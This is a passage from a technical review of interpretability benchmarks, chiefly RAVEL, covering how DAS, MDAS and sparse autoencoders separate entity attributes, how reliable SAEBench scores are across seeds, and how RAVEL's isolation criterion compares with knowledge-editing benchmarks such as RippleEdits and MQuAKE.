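DAS scores highest in every column, though by only 2 points for country in Gemma-2. Autoencoder latents match neurons for continent and language in Gemma-2 and score lower in the other four columns. DAS is trained here on the same score it is tested on, which also counts whether the other attributes stay the same, so it is closer to the MDAS of the 2024 ranking than to the original DAS. Its lead needs the same qualification as MDAS's, because it is the only method here that uses correct answers to build its features, not just to select them. *MIB* therefore treats DAS as an upper reference point for features learned without labels.

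The ranking of methods does not hold for arithmetic. The proposed algorithm for two-digit addition includes a variable for whether to carry a one. In Gemma-2, DAS reached 35% at its best layer, while masks on principal components and autoencoder latents reached 44%, all at chance level. In Llama-3.1, DAS scored highest, at 65%.

Even that figure may be misleading. Half of the test pairs differ in whether there is a carry but otherwise keep parts of the sum fixed. On these pairs, DAS appeared to find a carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1. But the carry always determines the tens digit of the answer in these pairs, so DAS may have found the digit instead. On random pairs, where the carry and the tens digit are independent, DAS failed completely. The models may store the carry in a form that no linear subspace can capture. They may also have no carry variable at all, so ranking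 methods by how well they find one means little.

### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to improve on these baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025) report that one team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The larger one adds a small two-layer neural network.

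On the city task in Llama-3.1, both extensions beat DAS by a wide margin at the best layer.

| Target attribute | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| Country | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| Language | 70 | 79 | 79 |

Country was the hardest of the three attributes for DAS, and its score improved the most. The averages over all layers also rose, by 8 to 12 points, so the gain doesn't depend on picking a favorable layer. The extra network gave no improvement over tanh.

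The gains were smaller elsewhere. For the answer position in Llama-3.1, the larger extension raised the best score on the simple questions from 91 to 94, a gain of between one and two questions out of 50. For the carry variable, the version with tanh reached 65%, the same as DAS.

Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear featurizer may be flexible enough to produce a variable that the model doesn't contain. They also say the larger extension uses its additional network only during training. If the final swap is an ordinary linear one, the network may have just helped training find a better subspace. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

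### Results on newer models

None of these later studies repeats the full 2024 comparison. HyperDAS was compared only with MDAS in the main results and was not tested on new entities. *MIB* covers three of the six attributes of one entity type, and the shared task added results for cities in only one model. Sun and colleagues' method and the nonlinear extensions of DAS both beat their baselines, but they were tested on different data and scored differently, so it is unknown which performs better.

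The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and all came out in 2024 or earlier. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a 2026 paper, still uses Llama-3.1-8B and tests MDAS on only one attribute, on which MDAS did poorly. Huang and colleagues warned in 2024 that a different architecture or training procedure could favour different methods. Testing that would require running the same seven methods, plus the newer ones, on a current open model with all five entity types and both splits.

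## Scoring sparse autoencoders and judging small differences

Huang and colleagues trained their own sparse autoencoders, one for each entity type. But most researchers who use autoencoders download ones already trained on general text and must choose among them. RAVEL has become one of the standard tests for comparing them. The scores often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers need to know how much a score varies by chance.

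### Four public autoencoders on GPT-2 small

In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger compared four public autoencoders for GPT-2 small. One, from OpenAI, keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each activation. Another, by Joseph Bloom, has the standard design. The other two, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were also trained to keep the model's output the same when it runs on the reconstructed activation. One of these ("e2e+ds") was also trained to keep the activations in later layers the same.

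Chaudhary and Geiger designed the test to be easy. They used only cities whose names are a single token, put five worked examples in each prompt, and split the city pairs at random, so the test cities also appeared in training. For each set of features, they trained one mask to change the country and another to change the continent.

The table shows the results at layer 1. Each cell lists the Cause score, the Isolation score and their average, called the Disentangle score. The last column shows how much of its knowledge of cities the model kept when it ran on the reconstructed activation with no swap, measured on the prompts for each target.

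| Features | Changing the country | Changing the continent | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 / 46 / 71 | 48 / 97 / 72 | 100 / 100 |
| DAS | 94 / 93 / 94 | 94 / 99 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95 / 51 / 73 | 49 / 97 / 73 | 95 / 95 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 49 / 36 / 43 | 37 / 52 / 45 | 56 / 47 |
| Apollo autoencoder (e2e) | 84 / 24 / 54 | 24 / 81 / 52 | 67 / 35 |
| Apollo autoencoder (e2e+ds) | 86 / 33 / 59 | 32 / 82 / 57 | 1 / 0 |

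The neuron masks swap 89% of the neurons for country and 12% for continent, and they do no better than the trivial swaps discussed earlier. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, a method would score about 73 on country by swapping the whole activation and about 73 on continent by swapping nothing.

The neuron mask looks trivial because both its size and its accuracies match those of a trivial swap. Size alone doesn't prove that a swap is trivial, since DAS swapped 76% of its dimensions to change the country and still preserved the continent in 93% of cases.

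The OpenAI autoencoder scored 73 for both targets. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that it matches the neurons but doesn't beat them. If the estimate that a trivial swap scores 73 is right, the autoencoder and the neurons only match a trivial swap. The two-point gap between the autoencoder and the neurons means little, because the test set has only about 320 swaps per target.

The empty swap, which Chaudhary and Geiger plot as a baseline, is hard to beat for continent but easy to beat for country. Few pairs of cities share a country, so the empty swap would score only a little above 50 on country, and a neuron mask that scores 71 would appear to be 20 points better. The full swap is a harder baseline to beat for country.

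The Bloom autoencoder scored about 30 points lower than OpenAI's, but this gap is weak evidence of how well its latents separate country from continent. If reconstruction made the model lose the same share of every kind of answer, the trivial score of 73 would fall to 41 for country and 34 for continent. Bloom's actual scores were 43 and 45.

Two of the Apollo results are hard to reconcile. With reconstructions from the e2e+ds autoencoder, the model got almost no facts about cities right, yet swaps through the same autoencoder produced the right country in 86% of cases. Both measurements feed the decoder's output back into the model, so one of the figures may be wrong.

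At layer 5, the OpenAI autoencoder scored 70 for both targets, and Bloom's scored 64 and 62. The two Apollo autoencoders kept 61% to 84% of the model's knowledge there but scored 39 to 44. By the same estimate, a trivial swap through them would have scored about 45 to 61. A mask can always make such a swap by selecting everything or nothing, so the training of the masks probably went wrong, and the low scores can't be blamed entirely on the latents.

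DAS is the only method that clearly beats the trivial swaps at both layers. An autoencoder with suitable latents could score as high.

### How SAEBench runs the test

SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, made this kind of experiment a routine test. It runs eight evaluations on an autoencoder, of which RAVEL is one. The RAVEL part uses Gemma-2-2B and works as follows:

1. Take two entity types with three attributes each. Cities have country, continent and language. Nobel laureates have country of birth, field and gender.
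2. Run the model on all the prompts, and keep the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy.
3. Save the residual stream at the last token of the name in both the base and the source prompt, and encode both activations as latents.
4. For each attribute, train a mask that selects which latents to copy. The training set has 7,000 examples. Half ask for the target attribute to change, and half ask for another attribute to stay the same. The mask sees each example twice, while its temperature falls from 1 to 0.0001.
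5. Copy the selected latents from source to base, decode the result and put it back into the residual stream. The model then completes the prompt.
6. Calculate the Cause and Isolation scores on 3,000 other examples and average them.

This is MDBM applied to latents instead of neurons, so only the selection of latents is supervised.

To show how well supervised features can score, Karvonen and colleagues trained a rotation and a mask together. This combination of MDAS and MDBM scored 0.87, after ten passes through the training data instead of two because it has more parameters to train. The score is not comparable with MDAS's 60.1 in the 2024 results, because SAEBench uses a different model and leaves out the attributes that were hardest to transfer to new entities, such as latitude and birth year.

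SAEBench also leaves out the reconstruction error, which *MIB* adds back after each swap. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and also reduced the Cause score. This makes sense, because the error comes from the base city's activation. But when the error is left out, an autoencoder also loses points for poor reconstruction.

The paper says only that the 3,000 test examples are separate from the training examples. It doesn't say whether they contain new cities or new templates, so a SAEBench score can't be matched to either of RAVEL's splits.

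RAVEL is the slowest of the eight evaluations. It takes about 45 minutes per autoencoder on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, after 45 minutes of preparation that later runs can reuse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the suite published in May 2026, found that the RAVEL code contains datasets only for Gemma-2-2B, so it can't score autoencoders for other models without changes. The audit also found that the code crashes with version 5.6.2 of Transformers, the software library that runs the model, because that version returns a layer's output in a different format.

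### Architecture, sparsity and width

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Their main results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the average number of latents active on a token, known as L0, ranged from 20 to 1,000.

The designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive. The original ReLU design penalises the sum of the latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each token, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number across a whole batch, so the number can vary between tokens. JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the first. This encourages the first group to represent general concepts.

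On RAVEL, the Matryoshka design scored highest and the ReLU design lowest. Across the whole suite, Matryoshka's advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents and often disappeared above 200.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute Matryoshka's strength to its handling of general and specific concepts. Standard training can cause a fault called feature absorption. For example, every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so activating both an "India" latent and an "Asia" latent is redundant. Training rewards an autoencoder for using fewer latents, so it may learn one latent for India and another for "Asia except India".

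Absorption should matter for RAVEL, where country and continent are related in this way. Suppose the base city is Mumbai and the "India" latent carries both facts. If the mask for continent excludes that latent, the model will still place Mumbai in Asia, but if the mask includes it, the country changes too. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on both RAVEL and SAEBench's separate test for absorption, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

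Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that RAVEL scores were highest when more than 400 latents were active. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 because the latents are then easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with very few active latents has to combine several concepts in each one.

Better reconstruction could also explain part of this effect. An autoencoder with more active latents reconstructs the activation more accurately, so fewer of the model's correct answers turn into wrong ones, which SAEBench counts as failures. Comparing the empty swap at each level of sparsity would show how much of the gain comes from better reconstruction. Until that is done, it's safest to compare autoencoders with similar L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves.

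They report that larger dictionaries made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate, and that Matryoshka was the exception. Their examples come from other tests in the suite, however, so this isn't direct evidence about RAVEL. The May 2026 audit scored two public autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection, both for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The one with 65,000 latents scored slightly higher (0.706) than the one with 16,000 (0.696), but the two may also differ in sparsity.

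### What new training methods do to the score

Researchers who propose a new kind of autoencoder now often report its RAVEL score from SAEBench. The largest recent gain comes from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which introduces a method called BeFOND.

A standard autoencoder calculates all its latents in one step. If two latents have similar directions, the same evidence can activate both. BeFOND has no encoder and instead estimates the latents in ten steps. At each step, a latent that already accounts for part of the activation reduces the evidence for similar latents. BeFOND also adjusts its learning rule so that rarely active latents don't learn more slowly than common ones.

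The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 524,288 latents. The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs for BeFOND and five for BatchTopK and the mean-field method.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 ± 0.001 | 50 million |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | – | – | 0.756 | 8 billion |
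| BatchTopK | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 ± 0.004 | 50 million |
| Mean-field inference | – | – | 0.685 ± 0.029 | 50 million |

BeFOND beats BatchTopK by about 0.08 on both halves of the test, so it didn't improve on one half by doing worse on the other. Its score is close to the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues reached with supervised features.

A wider dictionary gives the mask more latents to choose from, which could raise scores. A mask over 524,288 latents has as many trainable numbers as a 128-dimensional MDAS subspace in Llama2-7B, although each ends up as a yes or no. But the extra choice can't fully explain BeFOND's improvement, because its score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 as its dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, while the scores of the other designs levelled off.

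The mean-field method also estimates its latents in repeated steps, but it learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard training algorithm. It scored 0.063 below BatchTopK, a simpler method, and its scores varied much more between runs. Repeated estimation is therefore not enough by itself to improve the score.

The ranking of the standard designs also differs from SAEBench's, where Matryoshka led on RAVEL. BatchTopK was the strongest of the one-step autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens. They were eight times as wide as the widest ones Karvonen and colleagues trained and had a tenth as much training text. Either difference could have changed the ranking, so Matryoshka's lead may not hold in general.

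A second 2026 method left the score about the same. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, set out to reduce absorption and a related fault called feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower latents, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". During training, they find the most similar other latent for each latent and add a penalty to the loss:

penalty for a pair = (similarity of their directions)² × (size of the first latent's activations across the batch + size of the second's)

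A latent's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared values across the texts. If one latent has a value of 3 on one text and 4 on another, its size is 5. If one latent has the value of 3 on the first text and a different latent has the value of 4 on the second, their sizes add up to 7. The penalty therefore favours using one latent consistently. Pairs of latents with unrelated directions have a similarity of about zero, so the penalty hardly applies to them.

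Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Adding the penalty to BatchTopK reduced absorption, splitting and overlap between latents. However, they describe the result on RAVEL as comparable to plain BatchTopK, and present this as reassurance that the penalty does no harm.

The result also weakens the idea that absorption is the main factor that limits RAVEL scores. If it were, reducing absorption should have made country and continent easier to separate. The trained mask may already compensate for absorption by selecting several latents for one attribute. Also, SAEBench measures absorption with a spelling task, which checks for unexplained gaps in when first-letter latents activate, so an improvement there may not extend to facts about cities.

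Jin and colleagues do report gains on two other tests of separation in SAEBench. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one category leaves the classifiers for other categories intact. The audit found serious faults in both tests, so these gains don't make up for the lack of improvement on RAVEL.

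### How large a difference has to be

David Chanin, who wrote the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also co-authored SAEBench and the BeFOND paper. He ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, to measure how much chance affects the results. He then used the spread of the results to calculate the smallest difference that a comparison of single runs can reliably detect.

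If two autoencoders are equally good and repeated evaluations of each have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between one score from each has a variance of 2σ² and so a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, chance would produce a difference larger than 1.96 × σ√2 5% of the time.

The true σ is unknown, and Chanin estimated it from five runs. Such a small sample can easily give too low an estimate, so he replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. If s is the standard deviation of the five runs, then:

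smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

The audit gives the thresholds for Cause and Disentangle on the 65,000-latent autoencoder. The other thresholds in the table come from applying the same formula to the audit's published standard deviations.

| Score | 65,000 latents: mean (standard deviation) | Smallest reliable difference | 16,000 latents: mean (standard deviation) | Smallest reliable difference |
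|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 (0.019) | 0.075 | 0.655 (0.008) | 0.031 |
| Isolation | 0.736 (0.018) | 0.071 | 0.736 (0.011) | 0.043 |
| Disentangle | 0.706 (0.001) | 0.004 | 0.696 (0.003) | 0.012 |

A difference of 0.02 would therefore be convincing for the Disentangle score but too small to be reliable for the Cause score. The smallest reliable difference also depends on the autoencoder, and for the Disentangle score it is three times as large on the narrower one. The published standard deviation of 0.001 is rounded and comes from only five runs, so treating 0.004 as a universal threshold would be a mistake.

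In the BeFOND results, BeFOND leads BatchTopK by 0.079, more than six times the stricter threshold of 0.012, so chance in the evaluation can't explain the difference. Gemma Scope leads BatchTopK by only about 0.008, which is above the 0.004 threshold but below the 0.012 one.

That second comparison has a further problem, because the thresholds account for variation between evaluations of the same autoencoder but not between training runs. BatchTopK's score varied by 0.004 between training runs, and the comparison includes only one Gemma Scope autoencoder of this size. If Gemma Scope's scores varied as much between training runs as BatchTopK's, the gap would have to be about 0.012 to be convincing. The data therefore don't show which is better. Likewise, when Jin and colleagues call two scores comparable, this rules out a large change but not one of about 0.01.

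Repeating the evaluation lowers the thresholds. With S runs of each autoencoder, the audit calculates the threshold by multiplying s by √(2/S) and by the t-value for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This formula gives about 2.3 × s for three runs and 1.5 × s for five, but the audit reports about 1.6 × s and 1.0 × s. For the Cause score on the wider autoencoder, three runs of each would reduce the smallest reliable difference from 0.075 to about 0.043, and five would reduce it to about 0.028.

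### Why the average is steadier than its parts

The audit's description swaps the names of two RAVEL scores, but its figures show that it analysed them under SAEBench's definitions. The score it lists as "disentangle", 0.706, is exactly the average of 0.676 and 0.736. The same is true for the narrower autoencoder, allowing for rounding.

Repeated training runs already suggested that Cause and Isolation tend to move in opposite directions, and these repeated evaluations show it much more clearly. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of:

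½ × √(0.019² + 0.018²) = 0.013

The reported value is 0.001, which is possible only if the two scores move in opposite directions by almost the same amount. Their standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.99 on the wider autoencoder and about −0.85 on the narrower one, but five runs are too few for a precise estimate.

The likely reason is how the mask is trained. As with larger features, copying a few more latents tends to raise the Cause score and lower the Isolation score. The loss weights its Cause and Isolation halves equally, so masks that balance the two differently can have nearly the same loss, and the random seed may determine which mask training produces. For example, one run might score 0.695 on Cause and 0.717 on Isolation, and another 0.657 and 0.755, though both average 0.706.

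The audit recommends reporting the Disentangle score and avoiding the separate Cause and Isolation scores. That is sensible for ranking autoencoders from one run, but the Disentangle score alone doesn't show the balance between Cause and Isolation. Reporting the average and spread of each over several seeds would show that balance without giving too much weight to a single run.

### Tests with damaged and retrained autoencoders

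A steady score is useful only if it responds to differences in quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a basic check of this with two deliberately damaged versions of the 16,000-latent autoencoder. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so every latent wrote to the wrong direction. In the other, he randomized the weights but kept the usual number of latents active. The original scored 0.697 in this experiment, and the damaged versions scored 0.290 and 0.291.

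RAVEL passed this check, but three other evaluations did not detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder's output, which shuffling the decoder doesn't change. One of them, sparse probing, trains a small classifier on a few latents. The original scored 0.858 on it, and the version with the shuffled decoder scored 0.857.

The damaged versions show that the bottom of the RAVEL scale isn't zero. Even when the activation carries no useful information about the entity, the model can probably guess some common answers, such as the gender of a Nobel laureate. The damaged versions also help explain why an autoencoder with a random encoder scored 0.63 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Training could adapt that autoencoder's decoder to the random encoder, so the autoencoder could still learn to reconstruct activations. Much of the gap between 0.29 and 0.63 may therefore reflect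 better reconstruction rather than meaningful latents.

Telling good autoencoders apart is harder. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders with either 50 or 100 active latents and scored them repeatedly during training. The Disentangle score rose steadily, as a measure of quality should, but the Cause and Isolation scores hardly changed.

He then divided the spread between the four autoencoders by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between autoencoders are no larger than this fluctuation. The ratio was 2.6 for the Disentangle score, 1.0 for Cause and 0.7 for Isolation. It was between 5 and 7 for an expanded version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and 14 for plain reconstruction error.

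The next experiment was closer to the usual work of autoencoder developers, who compare small variations of the same design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in the number of nested groups used in each training step. He trained each version three times and divided the variation in every score into differences between versions, between training runs of the same version, and between checkpoints within a run.

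| Score | Between versions | Between training runs | Between checkpoints | Different winners in three sets of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% | 2 |
| Cause | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3 |
| Isolation | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% | 1 |

If all the versions were equally good, the first share would exceed 20% by chance less than once in a thousand times. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded 20%, including RAVEL's Disentangle score and four that measure reconstruction. RAVEL can therefore detect some differences between similar autoencoders.

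The benchmark still can't reliably rank similar versions of a sparse autoencoder from a single training run of each. Retraining the same version changed the Disentangle score as much as switching to another version did, and the best version wasn't the same in all three sets of runs. The rankings from different sets agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.2 (1 would mean identical rankings). For the Cause score, the best version was different in each set. A developer choosing between small variations therefore needs several training runs of each. One of the runs in this comparison took about three hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics card, before any evaluation.

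### No check against known features

These experiments show that the Disentangle score is repeatable and falls when an autoencoder is badly damaged. They don't show that a higher score means the autoencoder has found more of the model's real features, because nobody knows what those features are in Gemma-2-2B.

For three other evaluations, the audit avoids this problem with artificial data. It generates activations by adding directions from a known list of 16,384, trains autoencoders on these activations and measures how closely their latents match the list. A good evaluation should give higher scores to autoencoders whose latents match the list better. Sparse probing mostly did, but SCR gave an artificial autoencoder with perfect latents a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

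RAVEL can't be tested this way because the artificial activations don't come from a language model. After each swap, RAVEL uses the model's later layers to turn the altered activation into an answer such as "Asia" or "French". The artificial data come with no later layers, cities or questions. A comparable test would need a language model in which researchers already knew where each attribute was stored.

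## Working out why two attributes will not separate

Suppose every attempt to change a city's country also changes its language. The method may have found a poor feature, the model may store both attributes in the same directions, or the model may store only the country at the point of intervention and derive the language from it in later layers. The Disentangle score can be equally low in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at which attributes changed, at which layers and for which cities.

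### Reading a cross-attribute table

The Isolation score averages over all the other attributes, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. A city has five attributes besides its country. If swapping the country always changed the language but never affected the other four, the Isolation score would still be 80.

A cross-attribute table shows each effect separately. The experimenter swaps the feature for one attribute, asks about every attribute in turn, and records how often the answer becomes the source city's value. The percentages in this example are invented:

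| Question asked | Country feature | Continent feature | Latitude feature | Longitude feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continent | 70 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Latitude | 5 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Longitude | 5 | 5 | 45 | 55 |

Each column is for one feature. A number is the Cause score if the feature matches the question, and a leak otherwise. Swapping latitude also changes longitude, and vice versa, as would happen if they shared directions. Swapping the country usually changes the continent too, but swapping the continent does not change the country.

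A one-way leak like this probably happens either because the country feature includes the direction that encodes the continent or because later layers compute the continent from the country. To find out which, the experimenter can remove the continent feature's directions from the country feature and swap only what remains. If the continent still changes, later layers are probably computing it from the country.

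The experimenter should leave out pairs of cities that have the same value for the attribute being measured, even when that attribute isn't the target, because an unchanged answer would count as a leak.

Huang and colleagues plotted tables of this kind for cities. With DAS, swapping the continent feature changed the timezone in 62% of cases. That is nearly twice the feature's average rate, since its Isolation score of 67.3 means that swapping it changed the other attributes about a third of the time. The DAS features for all the other attributes also tended to change the continent and timezone.

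If the scoring code checks only the first token, part of this leak comes from the continent at the start of most timezone names.

MDAS shows that the leak in DAS was largely a failure of the method. The MDAS continent feature changed the continent in 69% of cases and had an Isolation score of 92.1, so the losses on the five other attributes totaled 39.5 percentage points. Even if the entire loss were in timezone, timezone would have stayed the same in about 60% of cases.

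MDAS also reduced most of the other leaks, and language and continent separated well. But it could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

### How much the agreement between methods shows

Huang and colleagues found that the same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. The table shows each city feature's Isolation score on new cities.

| Method | Trained to avoid leaks? | Country | Language | Latitude | Longitude | Continent | Timezone |
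|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial probe | No | 38.2 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 38.2 | 89.4 | 41.1 |
| DBM | No | 44.8 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| DAS | No | 30.1 | 36.3 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| MDBM | Yes | 58.6 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| MDAS | Yes | 82.7 | 86.4 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 92.9 |

With DBM, DAS and MDBM, the features for country, language, latitude and longitude all have lower Isolation scores than those for continent and timezone. With MDAS, only the scores for country and language are still noticeably low. Latitude and longitude no longer have low average scores, but the latitude feature's total loss is 43 points, so longitude could have changed in up to 43% of cases, while latitude itself changed in only 48%.

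This agreement is evidence about the model, because bad luck in training one method can't explain it. But it is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The adversarial probe, DBM and DAS have no penalty for leaks, so they could mix country and language even if the model stored them separately. MDBM and MDAS do have a penalty, but they use the same loss, and MDBM is limited to whole neurons, so most of the evidence comes from MDAS.

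All five methods also search only the activation at the last token of the city's name, one layer at a time. They all swap a linear subspace, since a set of neurons is a subspace whose directions are individual neurons. If the model stored the language at an earlier token, spread it over several layers or encoded it non-linearly, all five could fail. Their agreement suggests that country and language are hard to separate linearly in this one vector, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable in the model as a whole.

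Later results suggest that the failures are at least partly due to the methods. The non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 shared task beat DAS on cities, and Sun and colleagues beat MDAS there by letting HyperDAS choose the tokens. These gains show that earlier methods could be improved, but not whether country and language in particular were separated. *MIB* concludes that methods can generally locate and separate country, continent and language.

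### Why separation improves in later layers

In Llama2-7B, the Isolation score of the MDAS country feature rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the city's name.

Inference in later layers could produce the same pattern. After a swap at layer 8, the model has 24 more layers to infer the continent or language from the new country. After a swap at layer 16, only 16 layers remain, and the model may already have added the continent and language of Paris to the activation. Isolation would then rise because the model has less left to infer, even if the directions for the attributes never moved apart.

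An experimenter could test this by swapping the country at layer 8 and measuring the language information at each later layer. If the language information matches Tokyo's immediately after the swap, the country feature already included the language. If it shifts towards Tokyo's over several layers, the model is inferring the language from the country.

A rising average also doesn't show which attributes have separated. At layer 16, the country feature still lost 86.5 points across the five other attributes, so the language could still have changed in most cases. A cross-attribute table for each layer would show whether language improved along with the rest.

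### Should Paris stay in Europe?

Karvonen and colleagues describe a successful swap as one after which the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The obvious objection is that Paris would then be in Asia, so a model that still answers "Europe" is inconsistent. Keeping the language is less clearly inconsistent, because a French-speaking city in Japan would be unusual but possible.

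Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change the facts a model has learned, often treats changes to related facts as desirable. For example, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, say that moving Rome from Italy to France should also change the language spoken in Rome and the country where the Colosseum stands. RAVEL would count the change of language as a failure.

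Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. Four of them test whether an edit has the right consequences:

- Facts that follow logically from the edit should change.
- The model should be able to combine the new fact with other facts about its new value.
- It should also be able to use the new fact in questions that start from a different entity.
- The edit should still hold when the question uses another name for the same entity.

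The other two criteria test whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name his existing siblings. It should also give the same answers as before about facts about him that don't depend on his siblings. This last criterion, Relation Specificity, is the closest to RAVEL's Isolation score.

Cohen and colleagues decided which facts depend on each other by writing a list of dependent relations for each of the 54 relations they used. RAVEL's Isolation score is calculated as if all these lists were empty. This avoids difficult judgements, but even logical consequences of the intended change count as failures.

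Deciding which facts an edit should affect is difficult, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do it automatically. In one of their paper's examples, giving Prince a new sibling should not change his mother, but another example gives a rule for working out a person's mother from their sibling's mother.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences of an edit with questions that depend on a chain of facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. To answer correctly, the model must also retain the other fact in the chain, which is whom Sunak is married to.

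Existing editing methods did badly on this test. ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, made the model GPT-J recall 88% of the edited facts. But GPT-J's accuracy on questions about chains fell from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% afterwards.

CounterFact, an earlier benchmark, also tests whether an edit affects other entities. For example, if an edit makes the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, the model should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. This test matters when a method changes the model's weights, because the model uses the same weights for every entity. RAVEL doesn't need this test, because its swap lasts for only one answer and leaves the weights unchanged.

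| Benchmark | Example of a change | What should also change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Paris gets Tokyo's country | Nothing | Paris's other tested attributes |
| RippleEdits | Prince gets a new sibling | Facts that depend on his siblings | His existing siblings and unrelated facts about him |
| MQuAKE | Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister | The prime minister's spouse | The unedited facts in the chain |
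| CounterFact | The Louvre moves to Rome | Answers to rewordings of the same question | The locations of other Paris landmarks |

A researcher can measure consequences and side effects in the same experiment. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does this with MQuAKE, giving separate scores for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the question that combines them.

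RAVEL's answer to the objection is that it measures how well a method separates attributes inside the model, not whether the model's beliefs are consistent. The swap overwrites part of an activation; the experimenter doesn't tell the model that Paris has moved and ask what follows. "Europe" is the right answer only if the overwritten part contains the country and nothing else, and if the model doesn't infer the continent from the country.

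*MIB* makes this assumption explicit by proposing an algorithm for the city task that has separate variables for country, continent and language, with the question determining which one the model reports. In an alternative algorithm, the model would work out the continent from the country, so swapping the country would also change the continent answer to "Asia". An experimenter can score the same swaps against both algorithms. If the continent nearly always changes with the country, the second algorithm may describe the model better. But replacing the whole activation would also produce "Asia", so this result is informative only if the swap leaves some other attributes unchanged.

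After swapping the country, the experimenter can compare the model's outputs for two prompts, "Which continent is the country that Paris is in part of?" and "Paris is in the continent of". If the model outputs "Asia" for the first and "Europe" for the second, it probably stores the continent as a separate fact about Paris.

Instead of making the swap, the experimenter can also write "Imagine that Paris were in Japan" before the question. Cohen and colleagues used prompts like this as a baseline, and models got the consequences of a change right more often overall with these prompts than with methods that changed the weights. If the model still says that people in Paris speak French when the prompt places the city in Japan, but says "Japanese" after a swap, the swap has probably changed the city's language directly, as well as its country.

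The objection still matters for anyone who wants to edit a model's knowledge, because changing only Paris's country to Japan would leave the model's outputs placing Paris in both Japan and Europe. RAVEL's answer is reasonable for a test of representations, but describing the aim as changing what the model believes can confuse readers.

An edit can also change the model's answers about other facts without making the model consistent. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on a version of GPT-2, the model correctly answered only 27% of questions about logical consequences of the edit and 38% of questions about facts that should have stayed the same. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

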